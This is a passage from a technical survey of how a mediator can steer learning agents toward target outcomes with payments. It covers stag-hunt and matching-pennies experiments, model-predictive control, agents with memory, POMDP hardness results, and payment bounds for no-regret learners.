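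In the theory, the mediator maximises the probability of picking the right candidate. Huang and colleagues found that training works better if the mediator instead maximises the sum of the probabilities it assigns to the ten agents' true types. They can do this because the types are independent. Two numbers per agent, 20 in total, describe the whole belief, so a belief-tracking strategy might have been practical in this game too.

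They then compared three mediators: one given the rule, one that explores by plan, and one that explores at random for the same 30 rounds. In the first test all agents had a threshold of 0.75, in the second all were ordinary, and the third had five of each. Huang and colleagues report the gaps and costs only as plots. Planned exploration came close to the informed mediator on both gap and cost, and random exploration left clearly larger gaps. None of the tests included an agent with the lower threshold of 0.25.

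The goal is the probability that all ten agents choose A, so steering even one agent poorly can lower it substantially. If nine agents always choose A and the tenth does so half the time, the probability is 0.5. Even if every agent chooses A with probability 0.99, the goal is still about 0.1 below its maximum of 1.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, natural-policy-gradient agents circle the fifty-fifty equilibrium. Huang and colleagues trained a mediator with knowledge of the agents' learning rule to minimise the distance to that equilibrium, and the steered agents reached it. As in the stag hunt, a larger $\beta$ gave smaller gaps and higher costs.

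The known-rule theorem guarantees that a suitable strategy exists here, so the experiment tests only whether PPO finds one. The task is also easier than it looks, because a single round of payments below 2 can move the agents from any of the 25 starting profiles exactly to the equilibrium. This assumes that a win pays 1 and a loss pays −1, and uses the learning rate of 10 that Huang and colleagues state.

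Keeping them there is another matter. At that rate, each further round without payments multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by about ten.

### Neural-network agents in a grid world

So far the mediator has seen the agents' exact probabilities. If the agents are large neural networks or keep their policies private, it may see only their actions. Huang and colleagues test this case in a stag hunt on a three-by-three grid, with a stag in one corner and hares in the opposite one. The two agents start in the other two corners, so each is two moves from either prey. Each agent earns 0.25 if they reach the stag together and 0.1 if they reach the hares together. An agent that reaches the hares alone earns 0.2. After each catch the agents return to their corners. In an episode of 16 moves they can catch the stag eight times and earn 4 between them.

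Each agent is an image-processing network with thousands of parameters that learns by PPO. In each steering round the agents play 256 episodes. The mediator, also a neural network, receives the recorded positions and sets eight payments, one to each agent for each of four events:

- both agents reach the stag together;
- both reach the hares together;
- the agent reaches the stag without its partner;
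- the agent reaches the hares without its partner.

The third payment is the same insurance for lone hunters as in the one-step game. The agents learn to go for the hares without steering, but learn to hunt the stag with it. The steered result is an average over five training runs of about 48 hours each.

To justify a mediator that sees only recent play, Huang and colleagues treat the agents' policies as a hidden state $x_t$ and the recorded play as an observation $o_t$. The process is $m$-decodable if some function $\phi$ recovers the hidden state from the last few observations and payments:

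$$x_t=\phi(o_{t-m},u_{t-m},\dots,o_{t-1},u_{t-1},o_t).$$

If this holds, the mediator can forget everything older than $m$ rounds and still choose payments as well as if it saw the policies.

Huang and colleagues assume that the condition holds in the grid world, but it can hold only approximately. If an agent makes some choice half the time, 256 observations give the probability to within about three percentage points. The mediator also can't learn from them what the agent would do in positions it never visits. Even two networks that behave identically can have different parameters and so respond differently to the same payments. The mediator then has to infer the parameters as well as the policy, along with anything the training algorithm remembers, which is part of the problem of agents with memory.

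The condition also does not establish whether the target is reachable. The known-rule theorem covers only agents that store a separate probability for each action in each state and update by mirror descent, so it does not apply to PPO networks.

The planner in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* also observes only behaviour. After each season of play, it receives a noisy record of states and actions, which it uses to learn the agents' preferences rather than to track a changing policy.

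### Fitting the rule and planning a few steps ahead

Canyakmaz and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2025, do not train a strategy in advance. After fitting their polynomial learning rule, they steer by model-predictive control. At each step, the mediator uses the fitted rule to predict the next $M$ profiles and chooses the payments that minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{M}\|\pi_k-\pi^*\|^2+w_1\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\|u_k\|^2+w_2\sum_{k=1}^{M}\|u_k-u_{k-1}\|^2,$$

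where $\pi^*$ is the target and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. The three terms penalise distance from the target, large payments and sudden changes in payments. The mediator makes only the first of the planned payments, observes the new profile and plans again.

Replanning limits the damage from a wrong model. Canyakmaz and colleagues prove that if the fitted and true rules differ by at most $\eta$ everywhere, the predicted and true profiles after time $t$ differ by at most $t\,e^{Lt}\eta$, where $L$ measures how sharply one of the rules can change with the profile and the payments. For $L=1$, $t\,e^{Lt}$ is about 0.8 at $t=0.5$ and about 24,000 at $t=8$. A model that is good enough for planning a short way ahead could therefore be badly wrong over the whole run.

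They tested the method in three games:

- In a stag hunt, joint hunting pays 4, gathering always pays 3 and hunting alone pays 1, so the threshold is again 2/3. Four samples were enough to steer replicator learners from hunting probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 to (H, H) by about time 8.
- In matching pennies, the agents follow log-barrier dynamics, a rule that is not a polynomial. Six samples were enough in the example that the paper shows.
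- In a version of rock-paper-scissors where ties pay the first player 0.25, replicator learners behave chaotically. The mediator needed 11 samples, and it could lower the agents' rewards as well as raise them.

The table compares the polynomial with two other models fitted to data and used in the same planner. One is a small neural network trained with penalties for breaking the polynomial's constraints, and the other is a sparse regression without constraints. The error is the average distance between an action's final probability and its target.

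| Test | Error, polynomial | Error, neural network | Error, sparse regression | Control cost, polynomial | Control cost, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, 100 starts | 0.0002 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 50 | 1,090 |
| Matching pennies, 100 starts | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 226 | 269 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 100 starts | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 27 | 103 |
| 50 random stag hunts | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 371 | 1,080 |
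| 50 random two-action zero-sum games | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 72 | 131 |

The polynomial does best in every row, but the near-perfect result in the first row does not carry over to other stag hunts. An average error of 0.18 would result if the mediator failed completely in about nine of 50 games and succeeded in the rest. A payment limit too low for some of the payoff tables would have this effect. In the matching pennies row, Canyakmaz and colleagues gave the models 50 samples instead of 6, to be fair to the two that rely more on data.

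The control costs cannot be compared with Huang and colleagues' steering costs, because the planner penalises the size of the payments on offer, whether or not the agents collect them. However, the planner can restrict the agents' path as well as their destination. In one matching pennies example, the mediator steers the agents to the equilibrium while keeping them out of a region around one corner. Huang and colleagues' final-profile goal does not restrict the path.

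Canyakmaz and colleagues do not prove that their method steers agents to the target. They say it is an open question under what conditions a controlled game becomes stable.

### The dispute between the two methods

Canyakmaz and colleagues consider the main advantage of their method to be that it doesn't need a finite list of candidate rules containing the true one, or a simulator for each rule on the list. Huang and colleagues reply that their framework is more general, because picking the most likely candidate amounts to the same regression when the list consists of polynomial rules with Gaussian noise that satisfy the same constraints. They also argue that random payments are a poor way to explore.

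The evidence for this last point is the ten-agent experiment, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is not a like-for-like comparison. The mediator that explores at random is their adaptation of the rival method. It keeps the random payments, but picks a rule from the list instead of fitting a polynomial, and steers with a trained network instead of model-predictive control. The result therefore shows that planned exploration beats random exploration when agents reveal their type only at high payments, but not how the original method would perform.

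Huang and colleagues designed the game to make exploration hard, and say that exploration is not hard in the rival paper's games. Canyakmaz and colleagues' approximation theorem also does not cover the greedy agents, because it requires a learning rule without kinks, and a greedy agent's mean learning rate has a kink at the threshold, where it starts to fall. Planned exploration would probably help much less in the stag hunt or rock-paper-scissors, where every payment reveals something about the rule.

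### Experiments with other learned agents

Recent work on paying several learned agents mostly changes the problem so that the mediator does not have to follow their learning. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a leader who makes non-negative side payments to several followers. Each follower solves its own Markov decision process and does not affect the others, but the leader cares about their joint behaviour. The leader chooses payments $x$ and policies $\pi_i$ together, under the constraint

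$$\sum_i V_i(\pi_i;x_i)\ \ge\ \sum_i \max_{\pi'} V_i(\pi';x_i),$$

where $V_i$ is follower $i$'s value including payments. The constraint forces every policy to be a best response. If a follower has several best responses, it is assumed to choose the one that the leader prefers.

Wei and colleagues test their algorithm in a small grid world with random transitions. They prove that it converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the leader's objective to first order, but such a point can still be far from the best achievable outcome. The theorem does not cover followers who are still learning, and the model excludes the stag hunt because the followers' rewards in that game depend on each other.

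*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) reports an experiment on who should receive the added rewards. A language model designs rewards for two reinforcement-learning agents. In one task, the agents are chefs in a kitchen, and one supplies the other. The chefs learned to cooperate when both received credit for intermediate steps, but when only the chef who completed the step received credit, the average return fell by about 68, to 0.4. A hand-written reward failed in the same way. The experiment has no accompanying theorem on reach or cost, and it covers only two agents and one language model.

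Some studies use tools other than payments. The planner in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) is a neural network that divides a shared resource among neighbours. *CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms for cooperation among agents built on large language models, which read a description of the mechanism and act on it. The theorems on steering Markovian agents do not apply to these studies, because neither study has the steering rewards or the known family of learning rules that the theorems assume.

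## Agents with memory

The theorems so far assume that the mediator can predict the agents' next policies from their current policies and the payments. This assumption fails for agents with memory, because two groups with the same policies and the same rewards can move in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues leave such agents to future work, but in an appendix they briefly give a reduction for agents that remember a fixed number of rounds and remark that the general case is intractable. The reduction is sound, but the reachability theorem does not carry over with it. The remark is correct for arbitrary learning rules but implies little about the learners people use in practice.

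### Where memory comes from

Many optimisers use momentum, which means that each step includes a fraction $\mu$ of the previous one. For a natural-policy-gradient player in the stag hunt, the log-odds of hunting then follow

$$\ell_{t+1}=\ell_t+\mu\,(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})+\alpha\,(3q_t-2+b_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the partner's probability of hunting and $b_t$ the payment for hunting. Take two players who hunt half the time, with $\alpha=0.01$, $\mu=0.9$ and no payments. If their last step raised the log-odds by 0.02, the next one raises them by 0.013. If the last step lowered them by 0.02, the next one lowers them by 0.023.

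A mediator that overlooks momentum can miss badly. Suppose it uses the even push from the known-rule theorem to move both players from 0.2 to 0.5 in 500 rounds. Momentum makes each push count about ten times, and the players end up hunting practically always. Re-aiming every round at the remaining distance works much better. If the mediator tries to close 2% of the gap in log-odds per round, the players overshoot to about 0.6 after 23 rounds and then settle at 0.5. (The theorem on misjudged advantages, which introduced this method, does not cover momentum, because these players keep moving even when all advantages are zero.)

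A replay buffer stores past experience that an agent samples to learn from. Suppose the buffer spans 50 rounds, both players hunt half the time, and the mediator starts paying 1 for hunting. Without the payment, hunting is worth 0.5 less than gathering, so the payment must appear in at least half of the samples before hunting looks better, which takes at least 25 rounds. The delay also helps the mediator later, since the agent keeps learning from old payments after the mediator stops making them.

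A learning agent's value estimates can change for many rounds while its policy stays the same. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) pair a trained agent with a Q-learner in a game where both want to choose the same action but disagree about which. The Q-learner starts out preferring its own favourite. The trained agent keeps choosing the other action, and both earn nothing until the Q-learner's estimate for its favourite falls below its estimate for the other action. If those estimates start at 2 and 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, this takes 14 rounds. The Q-learner's policy is the same throughout those rounds, and then it switches to the other action.

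Kim and colleagues assume in their theory that each agent's update depends only on its current parameters and latest experience, but their algorithm uses a replay buffer and a second, delayed copy of its value network. Researchers often make this Markov assumption as an idealisation, even when their own learners violate it.

The mediator can sometimes infer what the agents remember. With momentum, the last two policies determine the previous step, so a mediator that sees exact policies can work out everything it needs. If the learning rule is deterministic and the mediator knows both the rule and the agents' initial memory, it can track any hidden quantity by simulation. This simulation fails when the rule or the initial memory is unknown, or when the agents learn from random samples that the mediator can't see.

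### Agents that remember a fixed number of rounds

Suppose the next profile depends on the last $m$ profiles and the last $m$ sets of modified rewards. Huang and colleagues define a longer state,

$$x_t=(\pi_{t-m+1},\,r+u_{t-m+1},\,\dots,\,\pi_{t-1},\,r+u_{t-1},\,\pi_t),$$

and the process becomes Markovian again: $x_{t+1}$ depends only on $x_t$ and the new reward $r+u_t$. The list of numbers that describes the state is about $m$ times longer. For $m=5$ in the stag hunt, it holds five profiles of two numbers each and four sets of four payments, or 26 numbers in all.

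This makes the earlier planning methods usable again. If the mediator knows the rule, some best strategy depends only on $x_t$ and the number of rounds left, and the mediator can search for it by reinforcement learning. The guarantee for the objective averaged over a list of candidate rules still holds, because its proof only compares the gaps and costs of two strategies and does not use the Markov property.

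The reachability proof, by contrast, needs more than a Markovian state. It depends on mirror descent, in which every advantage shifts a score by a known amount, so the mediator can set the size and direction of each step. For example, an agent that always returns to the policy it used one round earlier, so that $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_{t-1}$, fits the reduction with $m=2$. But it only alternates between its first two policies, whatever rewards the mediator adds.

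A more ordinary learner can also get stuck. Suppose a Q-learner in the stag hunt learns only from rewards it receives, never explores, and values gathering at 2 and hunting at 0. It keeps gathering, because gathering always earns at least 2 and the mediator cannot fine it for doing so. Since it never hunts, it never receives a payment for hunting, and no payment cap is high enough to change its behavior. Even rare exploration solves this problem, because the agent then sometimes collects the payment for hunting and can learn from it.

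Momentum does not limit reach in this way, because the payment still enters the update directly. A large enough payment can offset the carried-over step and move the stag-hunt players to any fully mixed policy in one round. Their policies will keep changing afterwards unless the mediator also cancels the momentum. Reach therefore has to be analyzed separately for each kind of memory.

### A secret sequence

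The following agent is invented for illustration. At first it gathers in every round, and the mediator pays it either 1 or 0 each time. Once the last $m$ payments match a secret sequence of zeros and ones, the agent switches permanently to hunting. Until then, its policy doesn't reveal how close the mediator is to matching the sequence.

If the mediator knows the sequence, it needs $m$ rounds and pays at most $m$. Otherwise it has to search through up to $2^m$ sequences. It can overlap its attempts, since each new payment completes a new string of length $m$, but in $T$ rounds it can test at most $T-m+1$ strings. If every sequence is equally likely, its chance of success is therefore at most

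$$\frac{T-m+1}{2^m}.$$

For $m=20$ and 500 rounds, that is about 1 in 2,200. The mediator needs $2^{20}+19=1{,}048{,}595$ rounds to be certain of success. That many rounds are enough if it uses a de Bruijn sequence, which contains every 20-bit string once, and the payments then total 524,288.

Three different failures are easy to confuse here:

- The target may be out of reach, as with the agent that only alternates between two policies. Knowing the agent's rule doesn't help.
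- A route may exist that the mediator has no reliable way to find. If the agent stops listening for good after the first wrong payment, the chance of success is $2^{-m}$ however long the run.
- The mediator may be able to find the route, but only at great cost, as in the search over a million rounds.

The finite list of candidate rules from the earlier sections doesn't help much with the secret sequence. Almost every payment leads nearly all candidates to predict the same next policy, so the condition behind the bound on identification time fails. If a single update could always separate any two candidates perfectly, the bound would be about 74 rounds for $m=20$ and a 1% chance of error, because it grows only with the logarithm of the list's $2^m$ entries.

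The problem becomes easy if the agent's policy shows how many of the latest payments match the beginning of the sequence, for example through tiny changes in its probability of hunting. The agent remembers just as much as before, but the mediator can now see its progress, so it can test one bit at a time, re-entering the bits it already knows after a mistake. For $m=20$, it needs at most 230 rounds.

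### What the hardness results cover

Huang and colleagues base their remark on partially observed Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a decision-maker sees only an observation that depends on a hidden state. In steering, the agents' memory is the hidden state, their policy profile is the observation, and the payments are the actions.

This correspondence shows that steering agents with memory is a POMDP. Proving that steering is as hard as the hardest POMDPs would also require a translation in the other direction, from POMDPs to steering problems. Huang and colleagues do not give one, but it is not hard to construct if the learning rule can be anything. An agent can store the hidden state of a hard problem in its memory, read payments as actions and display the observation through its policy. The secret sequence example does this for one standard hard problem. The argument does not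 apply to a learner with momentum or a replay buffer, because its learning rule cannot be chosen so freely.

The hardness results concern two tasks. The first is planning in a POMDP whose rules are fully known, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 to be computationally intractable in the worst case. The second is learning an unknown POMDP. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) cites lower bounds on the number of samples needed for this, which grow exponentially with episode length.

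The usual proof of the second result uses a combination lock. The version in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) has a good and a bad hidden state, and the learner sees the same dummy observation for the first $m-1$ steps. It finds out only at step $m$ whether its actions kept it in the good state. With $A$ actions to choose from, it needs on the order of $A^{m-1}$ attempts. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the task to a slot-machine problem with one arm for every sequence of actions.

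In these proofs the learner can start again after each attempt, while the mediator has only one run. But restarting does not always help. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) builds a lock that repeats the same binary key of length $L$ in every block. With ordinary runs, the learner needs a number of samples exponential in $L$ to guess the key, and learning the best policy remains inefficient even if it can restart from a spread of later states.

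These bounds do not apply to some POMDPs. In one group, the observations reveal enough about the hidden state, as with the agent whose policy shows its progress. In another, the last $m$ observations and actions determine the hidden state, which Huang and colleagues assume in the grid-world experiment. Efroni and colleagues turn such a problem into an ordinary Markov decision process by treating the last $m$ observations and actions as one "megastate", much as in the reduction above.

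The phrase "$m$ times larger" refers to the description of the state, which grows in proportion to $m$, but the number of possible states grows exponentially. Efroni and colleagues count up to $O^mA^{m-1}$ megastates with $O$ possible observations and $A$ actions, which is 524,288 for $m=10$ and two of each. They also prove that some problems of this kind need on the order of $A^m$ samples, so no method can avoid exponential growth in general. Huang and colleagues' statement that the reduction is tractable for small $m$ is fair if $m$ is truly small. For larger $m$, the mediator needs to know more about the rule, for example that it depends on the past only through one running sum.

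In *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, Masoumian and Wright (2024) come closer to the mediator's situation because their learner has a single unbroken run. It plays a repeated game against an opponent whose fixed strategy depends on the last $m$ plays. The learner's shortfall from the best possible average reward grows exponentially with $m$, and they prove that this is unavoidable. Not knowing $m$ only multiplies their bound by the number of memory lengths the learner has to consider. However, their learner influences the opponent through its own moves and aims for high average reward rather than a chosen final policy.

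Computation is another source of difficulty, besides memory. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) study a player who wants to maximize its total reward over $T$ rounds and knows exactly how its opponent learns. The opponent uses multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret rule. They prove that unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $T$ can always come within a certain small fraction of $T$ of the best total. The proof encodes a travelling-salesman problem, in which the player must lead the learner through a good tour of cities, and it uses games whose number of actions grows with $T$. For games with two actions per player, Assos and colleagues cite an earlier efficient algorithm.

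This learner is Markovian, as the next part shows, so a Markovian rule does not guarantee easy steering. Steering is hard here because the player can influence the learner only through its own moves. A mediator with a high enough payment cap can cancel the learner's preferences and steer it with the explicit formula from the known-rule theorem.

### Where Markovian and no-regret agents overlap

Multiplicative weights appears to remember everything, since it chooses each action according to the total that the action would have earned so far. In a game with one state and one step, it is the same rule as natural policy gradient. The policy's average $V_t$ drops out when the agent rescales its probabilities, so applying the update again and again gives

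$$\pi_{T+1}(a)\ \propto\ \pi_T(a)\,e^{\alpha Q_T(a)}\ \propto\ \cdots\ \propto\ \pi_1(a)\,\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}Q_t(a)\Big).$$

With a uniform initial policy, this rule is multiplicative weights with step size $\alpha$. The whole past affects each update, but only through the current policy.

The rule has low regret only if the step size is right. For $k$ actions and rewards that span a range $R$, the standard bound on regret is

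$$\frac{\ln k}{\alpha}+\frac{\alpha TR^2}{8}.$$

In the stag hunt with $\alpha=0.01$, 500 rounds, no payments and players who start at one half, the regret bound is about 85, or 0.17 per round. If $\alpha$ stays fixed as $T$ grows, the bound per round never falls below 0.03. For average regret to vanish, $\alpha$ has to shrink, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

With several states, the argument breaks down even for a well-chosen step size. The regret in round $t$ against a fixed policy $\tilde\pi$ is

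$$\sum_{h,s}d_{t,h}(s)\sum_a\tilde\pi_h(a\mid s)\,A_{t,h}(s,a),$$

where $d_{t,h}(s)$ is the probability that $\tilde\pi$ would reach state $s$ at step $h$. If this probability is the same in every round, low regret in each state adds up to low regret overall. But it can depend on what the other agents do, and their policies change while they learn. Natural policy gradient ignores these changing weights, so the bound for one state no longer carries over.

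Many Markovian agents lie outside the no-regret class. Examples include an agent that never changes its policy and a natural-policy-gradient agent with a learning rate of 10, the value Huang and colleagues use in matching pennies. Suppose the second agent has two actions, A and B. Action A earns 0.5 in the first round, and after that the actions alternate in earning 1, starting with B. From then on, the agent puts over 99% of its probability on the action that is about to earn nothing. It averages less than 0.01 per round, while always playing either action would average about 0.5.

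No-regret agents can use any amount of memory in any way that keeps regret low. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* explains why a mediator therefore cannot measure how much more an agent values one of two actions by raising the payment for the other until the agent switches. Suppose the agent uses multiplicative weights and the first action has been better by 0.5 for 1,000 rounds. If the mediator now makes the second action better by 0.1, the agent takes 5,000 rounds to become indifferent. The problem is worse if the agent has a regret of $-K$ for every action, because the mediator then cannot predict anything about what it will do in the next $K$ rounds.

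Yorulmaz and Başar avoid part of this problem by assuming that agents keep a separate learning state for each context, a label that the mediator assigns to each round. Agents start learning from scratch when a label is new, and resume from the state they stored for it when the label is used again. This gives the mediator something like the reset that Huang and colleagues rule out, but only if the agents do keep these states separate.

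The agent with the secret sequence is not a no-regret agent, because it would forever ignore a standing offer of 10 for hunting. Memory alone does not make a target unreachable. Widmer and colleagues prove that a mediator can steer very large populations of no-regret agents to any target policy without knowing the environment.

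## No-regret agents and payments that vanish on average

Zhang and colleagues prove that a mediator can steer no-regret agents to any pure Nash equilibrium while its average payment per round goes to zero, even though the agents may use their whole past. The mediator only needs to know the game and a bound $R(T)$ on the agents' regret. The total payment keeps growing, and for two agents over a million rounds, its guaranteed upper bound is about 179,000 times the largest possible one-round reward for each agent.

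All rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. With payments, an agent can earn up to $U_{\max}+1$ in a round, and $R(T)$ bounds the agent's regret divided by $U_{\max}+1$.

### Agents who wait the budget out

Zhang and colleagues prove that steering is impossible if the mediator may spend at most $B$ in total, however long the run. Their proof describes agents who outlast the budget in a two-action coordination game, but the same agents can play the stag hunt. Its payoffs, divided by five, are 1 for joint hunting, 0.4 for joint gathering, 0.8 for gathering beside a hunter and 0 for hunting alone.

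For the first $B^2$ rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the game that includes the payments, so they build up no regret. After that, they look at the payments on offer in each round:

- If (G, G) is an equilibrium with the payments included, they both gather.
- If it isn't, some agent would gain by hunting alone, so the mediator must have promised that agent more than 0.4 for doing so. The agents then play exactly that outcome and collect the money.

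Each round of collecting costs the mediator more than 0.4, so a budget of $B$ allows at most $2.5B$ such rounds. Each collecting round adds at most 1 to an agent's regret, and the gathering rounds add nothing. After $B^2$ rounds, a regret allowance of $2.5\sqrt T$ is enough to cover all the collecting rounds. The agents therefore have no regret in the long run, yet they gather in all but finitely many rounds. With a budget of 100, they do something other than gather in at most 10,250 rounds.

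The no-regret assumption allows these agents, so any guarantee based on it alone must cover them, even though they are contrived and coordinate implausibly well.

The same count shows roughly how fast the budget must grow, although Zhang and colleagues do not state this bound. If the run has known length $T$ and the regret allowance is $\sqrt T$, the agents can skip the initial wait and collect for $\sqrt T$ rounds without exceeding the allowance. A mediator who spends less than $0.4\sqrt T$ in total (400 over a million rounds) cannot get them to hunt.

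### A small bonus and compensation

For one-step games, the solution adds a bonus to the promise that makes a pure equilibrium free under $k$-implementation. Let $d=(d^1,\dots,d^N)$ be the target, with one action for each agent. In every round the mediator pays

$$u^n(a)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } a^n=d^n \text{ and all the others play their part of } d,\\ \alpha+1 & \text{if } a^n=d^n \text{ and someone else does not},\\ 0 & \text{if } a^n\neq d^n.\end{cases}$$

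The agent now earns at least $\alpha$ more from the target action $d^n$ than from any other action, whatever the other agents do. If the others all play $d$, then $d^n is already a best reply because $d$ is an equilibrium, and the bonus adds the margin of $\alpha$. If any of them deviates, the compensation of 1 covers anything the agent could lose by playing $d^n$, because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

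Let $\delta^n$ be agent $n$'s average probability of departing from the target. Every departure costs the agent at least $\alpha$, so its regret is at least $\alpha\,\delta^nT$. With $\alpha\le1$ the cap is at most 2, and the regret before division is at most $3R(T)$. Adding up over the agents gives

$$\sum_n\delta^n\ \le\ \frac{3NR(T)}{\alpha T}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4NR(T)}{T}.$$

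The directness gap is at most twice this sum. An agent collects $\alpha$ at most once per round, plus 1 in rounds where another agent departs, so

$$\text{directness gap}\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\alpha},\qquad \text{average payment per agent}\le\alpha+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

A larger bonus makes departures rarer but costs more in every round when the agents comply. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt\varepsilon$ bounds both quantities by $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. If $R(T)=\sqrt T$, the bound is $4\sqrt N\,T^{-1/4}$.

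For two agents and a million rounds, $\varepsilon=0.008$ and the bound is 0.179 per round, so each agent may collect up to about 179,000 in total. About half of this is the bonus of 0.089 per round, or 89,000 per agent, which the mediator pays if the agents comply. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 100 billion rounds.

If the target is pure, agents cannot match it on average by cycling around it, because any round spent elsewhere increases the gap. A gap of 0.179 therefore means that the agents produce some other outcome in at most 9% of rounds.

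The bonus is unnecessary if the target is a strict equilibrium. In the stag hunt, compensation alone makes hunting better than gathering by 0.2 when the partner hunts and by 0.6 when the partner gathers. With 0.2 in place of $\alpha$, the same calculation shows that each agent gathers in at most 10,000 of a million rounds, so its partner collects at most 10,000 in payments instead of 179,000. This bound is of order $\sqrt T$, as is the minimum of $0.4\sqrt T$, so only the constant can be improved for strict targets.

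### Seeing strategies and seeing play

Zhang and colleagues prove their main results for extensive-form games, which are games written as trees. At each node, either an agent or chance moves, and each leaf gives every agent a reward. Nodes that an agent cannot tell apart form an information set, and the agent must choose the same way at all of them. A strategy specifies a choice at every information set. The stag hunt can be written as a tree with four leaves. The row agent moves first, and the column agent then chooses without seeing that move, so the column agent's two nodes form one information set.

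A mediator only needs to see the actions in a one-step game, but a round of play in a larger game tree follows only one path, so the mediator may not find out what an agent would have done elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a mediator who sees full strategies from one who sees only the leaf that play reaches.

If the mediator sees full strategies, it can calculate exactly how much the others' departures cost an agent, and pay the difference. With $\pi$ for the profile the agents play and $J^n$ for agent $n$'s expected reward, the payment is

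$$u^n(\pi)=\alpha\,\langle d^n,\pi^n\rangle+\big[J^n(\pi^n,d^{-n})-J^n(\pi)\big]-\min_{\tilde\pi^n}\big[J^n(\tilde\pi^n,d^{-n})-J^n(\tilde\pi^n,\pi^{-n})\big].$$

The product $\langle d^n,\pi^n\rangle$ measures how closely the agent's choices agree with its part of the target. The middle bracket replaces the reward the agent gets with the one it would have got if all the other agents had followed the target. The last term does not depend on the agent's own strategy and only keeps the payment from being negative.

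For example, if the column agent gathers instead of hunting in the scaled stag hunt, the row agent's payoff falls by 1 if it hunts and by 0.4 if it gathers. The mediator subtracts the smaller loss, 0.4, from each, so it pays the row agent 0.6 plus the bonus for hunting and nothing for gathering. Hunting is then better by 0.2 plus the bonus, the same margin as when the column agent hunts.

Each agent therefore faces the same problem in every round, as if all the others already followed the target. Its part of the target is a best reply, and the bonus makes it the only best reply. No payment exceeds 3, and with $\alpha=\sqrt\varepsilon$ the average payment and the directness gap are at most $3|Z|\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $|Z|$ is the number of leaves. The rate is again $T^{-1/4}$, but the factor $|Z|$ makes the bound large. With two agents, 100 leaves and regret of $\sqrt T$, the bound falls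 below 1 only after about 500 billion rounds. Zhang and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise such factors and that improvements are very likely possible.

### Why a constant cap can fail

If the mediator sees only the leaf, no constant cap on payments is enough for every game. The counterexample is a stag hunt with many agents, and four are enough to rule out a cap of 1. Chance selects one of five situations with equal probability. In each of the first four, one particular agent moves alone and earns 0.5 for gathering or 0 for hunting. In the fifth, all four agents move in turn, starting with a random agent. If any agent gathers, the round ends and everyone earns 0. If all four hunt, everyone earns 1. Agents never know which situation they are in.

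If everyone hunts, each agent earns 0.2 per round on average. If everyone gathers, each earns 0.1, and an agent who switches to hunting gives up that 0.1. To move an agent away from universal gathering, the mediator has to make up this loss, and there are only two leaves where a payment for hunting would help:

- **The agent moves alone and hunts.** This happens in a fifth of rounds, so a payment of 0.5 would be enough. But the leaf looks the same when everybody hunts, so the mediator would have to go on paying at the target for ever.
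- **The agent moves first in the group, hunts, and the next agent gathers.** The mediator would never owe this payment at the target. But the leaf comes up in only a twentieth of rounds, so the payment would have to be 2, and the cap is 1.

Agents who gather whenever universal gathering is an equilibrium with the payments included, and otherwise play some other equilibrium, never have any regret. In any round where some agent hunts less than half the time, the agents' total reward falls short of the best possible 0.8 by at least 0.2. If every agent hunts at least half the time, universal gathering cannot have been an equilibrium, so the mediator must be offering some agent at least 0.1 on average to hunt alone. The group leaf supplies at most 0.05 of that. The rest, at least 0.05, must come from the leaf where the agent moves alone, and the agent collects at least half of it, or 0.025 per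 round. The shortfall and the payments therefore cannot both vanish on average.

For a larger cap, the same game with more agents works, because the group leaf becomes rarer. Zhang and colleagues use four times as many agents as the cap. (Their general formula would give 0.05 here instead of 0.025, because of a slip in a subtraction, but this does not affect the conclusion.)

A mediator that sees full strategies avoids this problem. When an agent moves alone and hunts, the mediator knows whether the others would have gathered, so it can limit compensation to cases where they would have.

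### A cap that grows with the run

Steering from observed play becomes possible again if the cap can grow with $T$. After each round, the mediator checks which agents followed the target along the path of play. It pays each agent a small $\alpha$ if everyone did, and otherwise pays the full cap to every agent who did. In the four-agent game, once the cap is above 2, the payment at the group leaf makes hunting worthwhile even if everyone else gathers.

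The proof is harder than before, because these payments do not make the target dominant. An agent's incentives are right only if the others mostly follow the target, and the same is true of each of the others. Zhang and colleagues get around this circularity by showing that an agent who departed often while others were also departing would miss many payments at the cap, and so build up too much regret. Each agent therefore has nearly the incentives it would have if the others complied. If $\Delta$ is the average frequency of departures, summed over the agents, and now $\varepsilon=R(T)/T$, their argument leads to

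$$\alpha\Delta-\frac{4|Z|}{U_{\max}}\Delta\ \le\ 2U_{\max}\,\varepsilon.$$

The second term on the left is the disturbance that agents cause each other, and a higher cap makes it smaller. But a higher cap also increases the right-hand side, because the regret bound scales with the most an agent can earn. Zhang and colleagues balance the two with

$$\alpha=4|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{1/4},\qquad U_{\max}=2|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{-1/4}.$$

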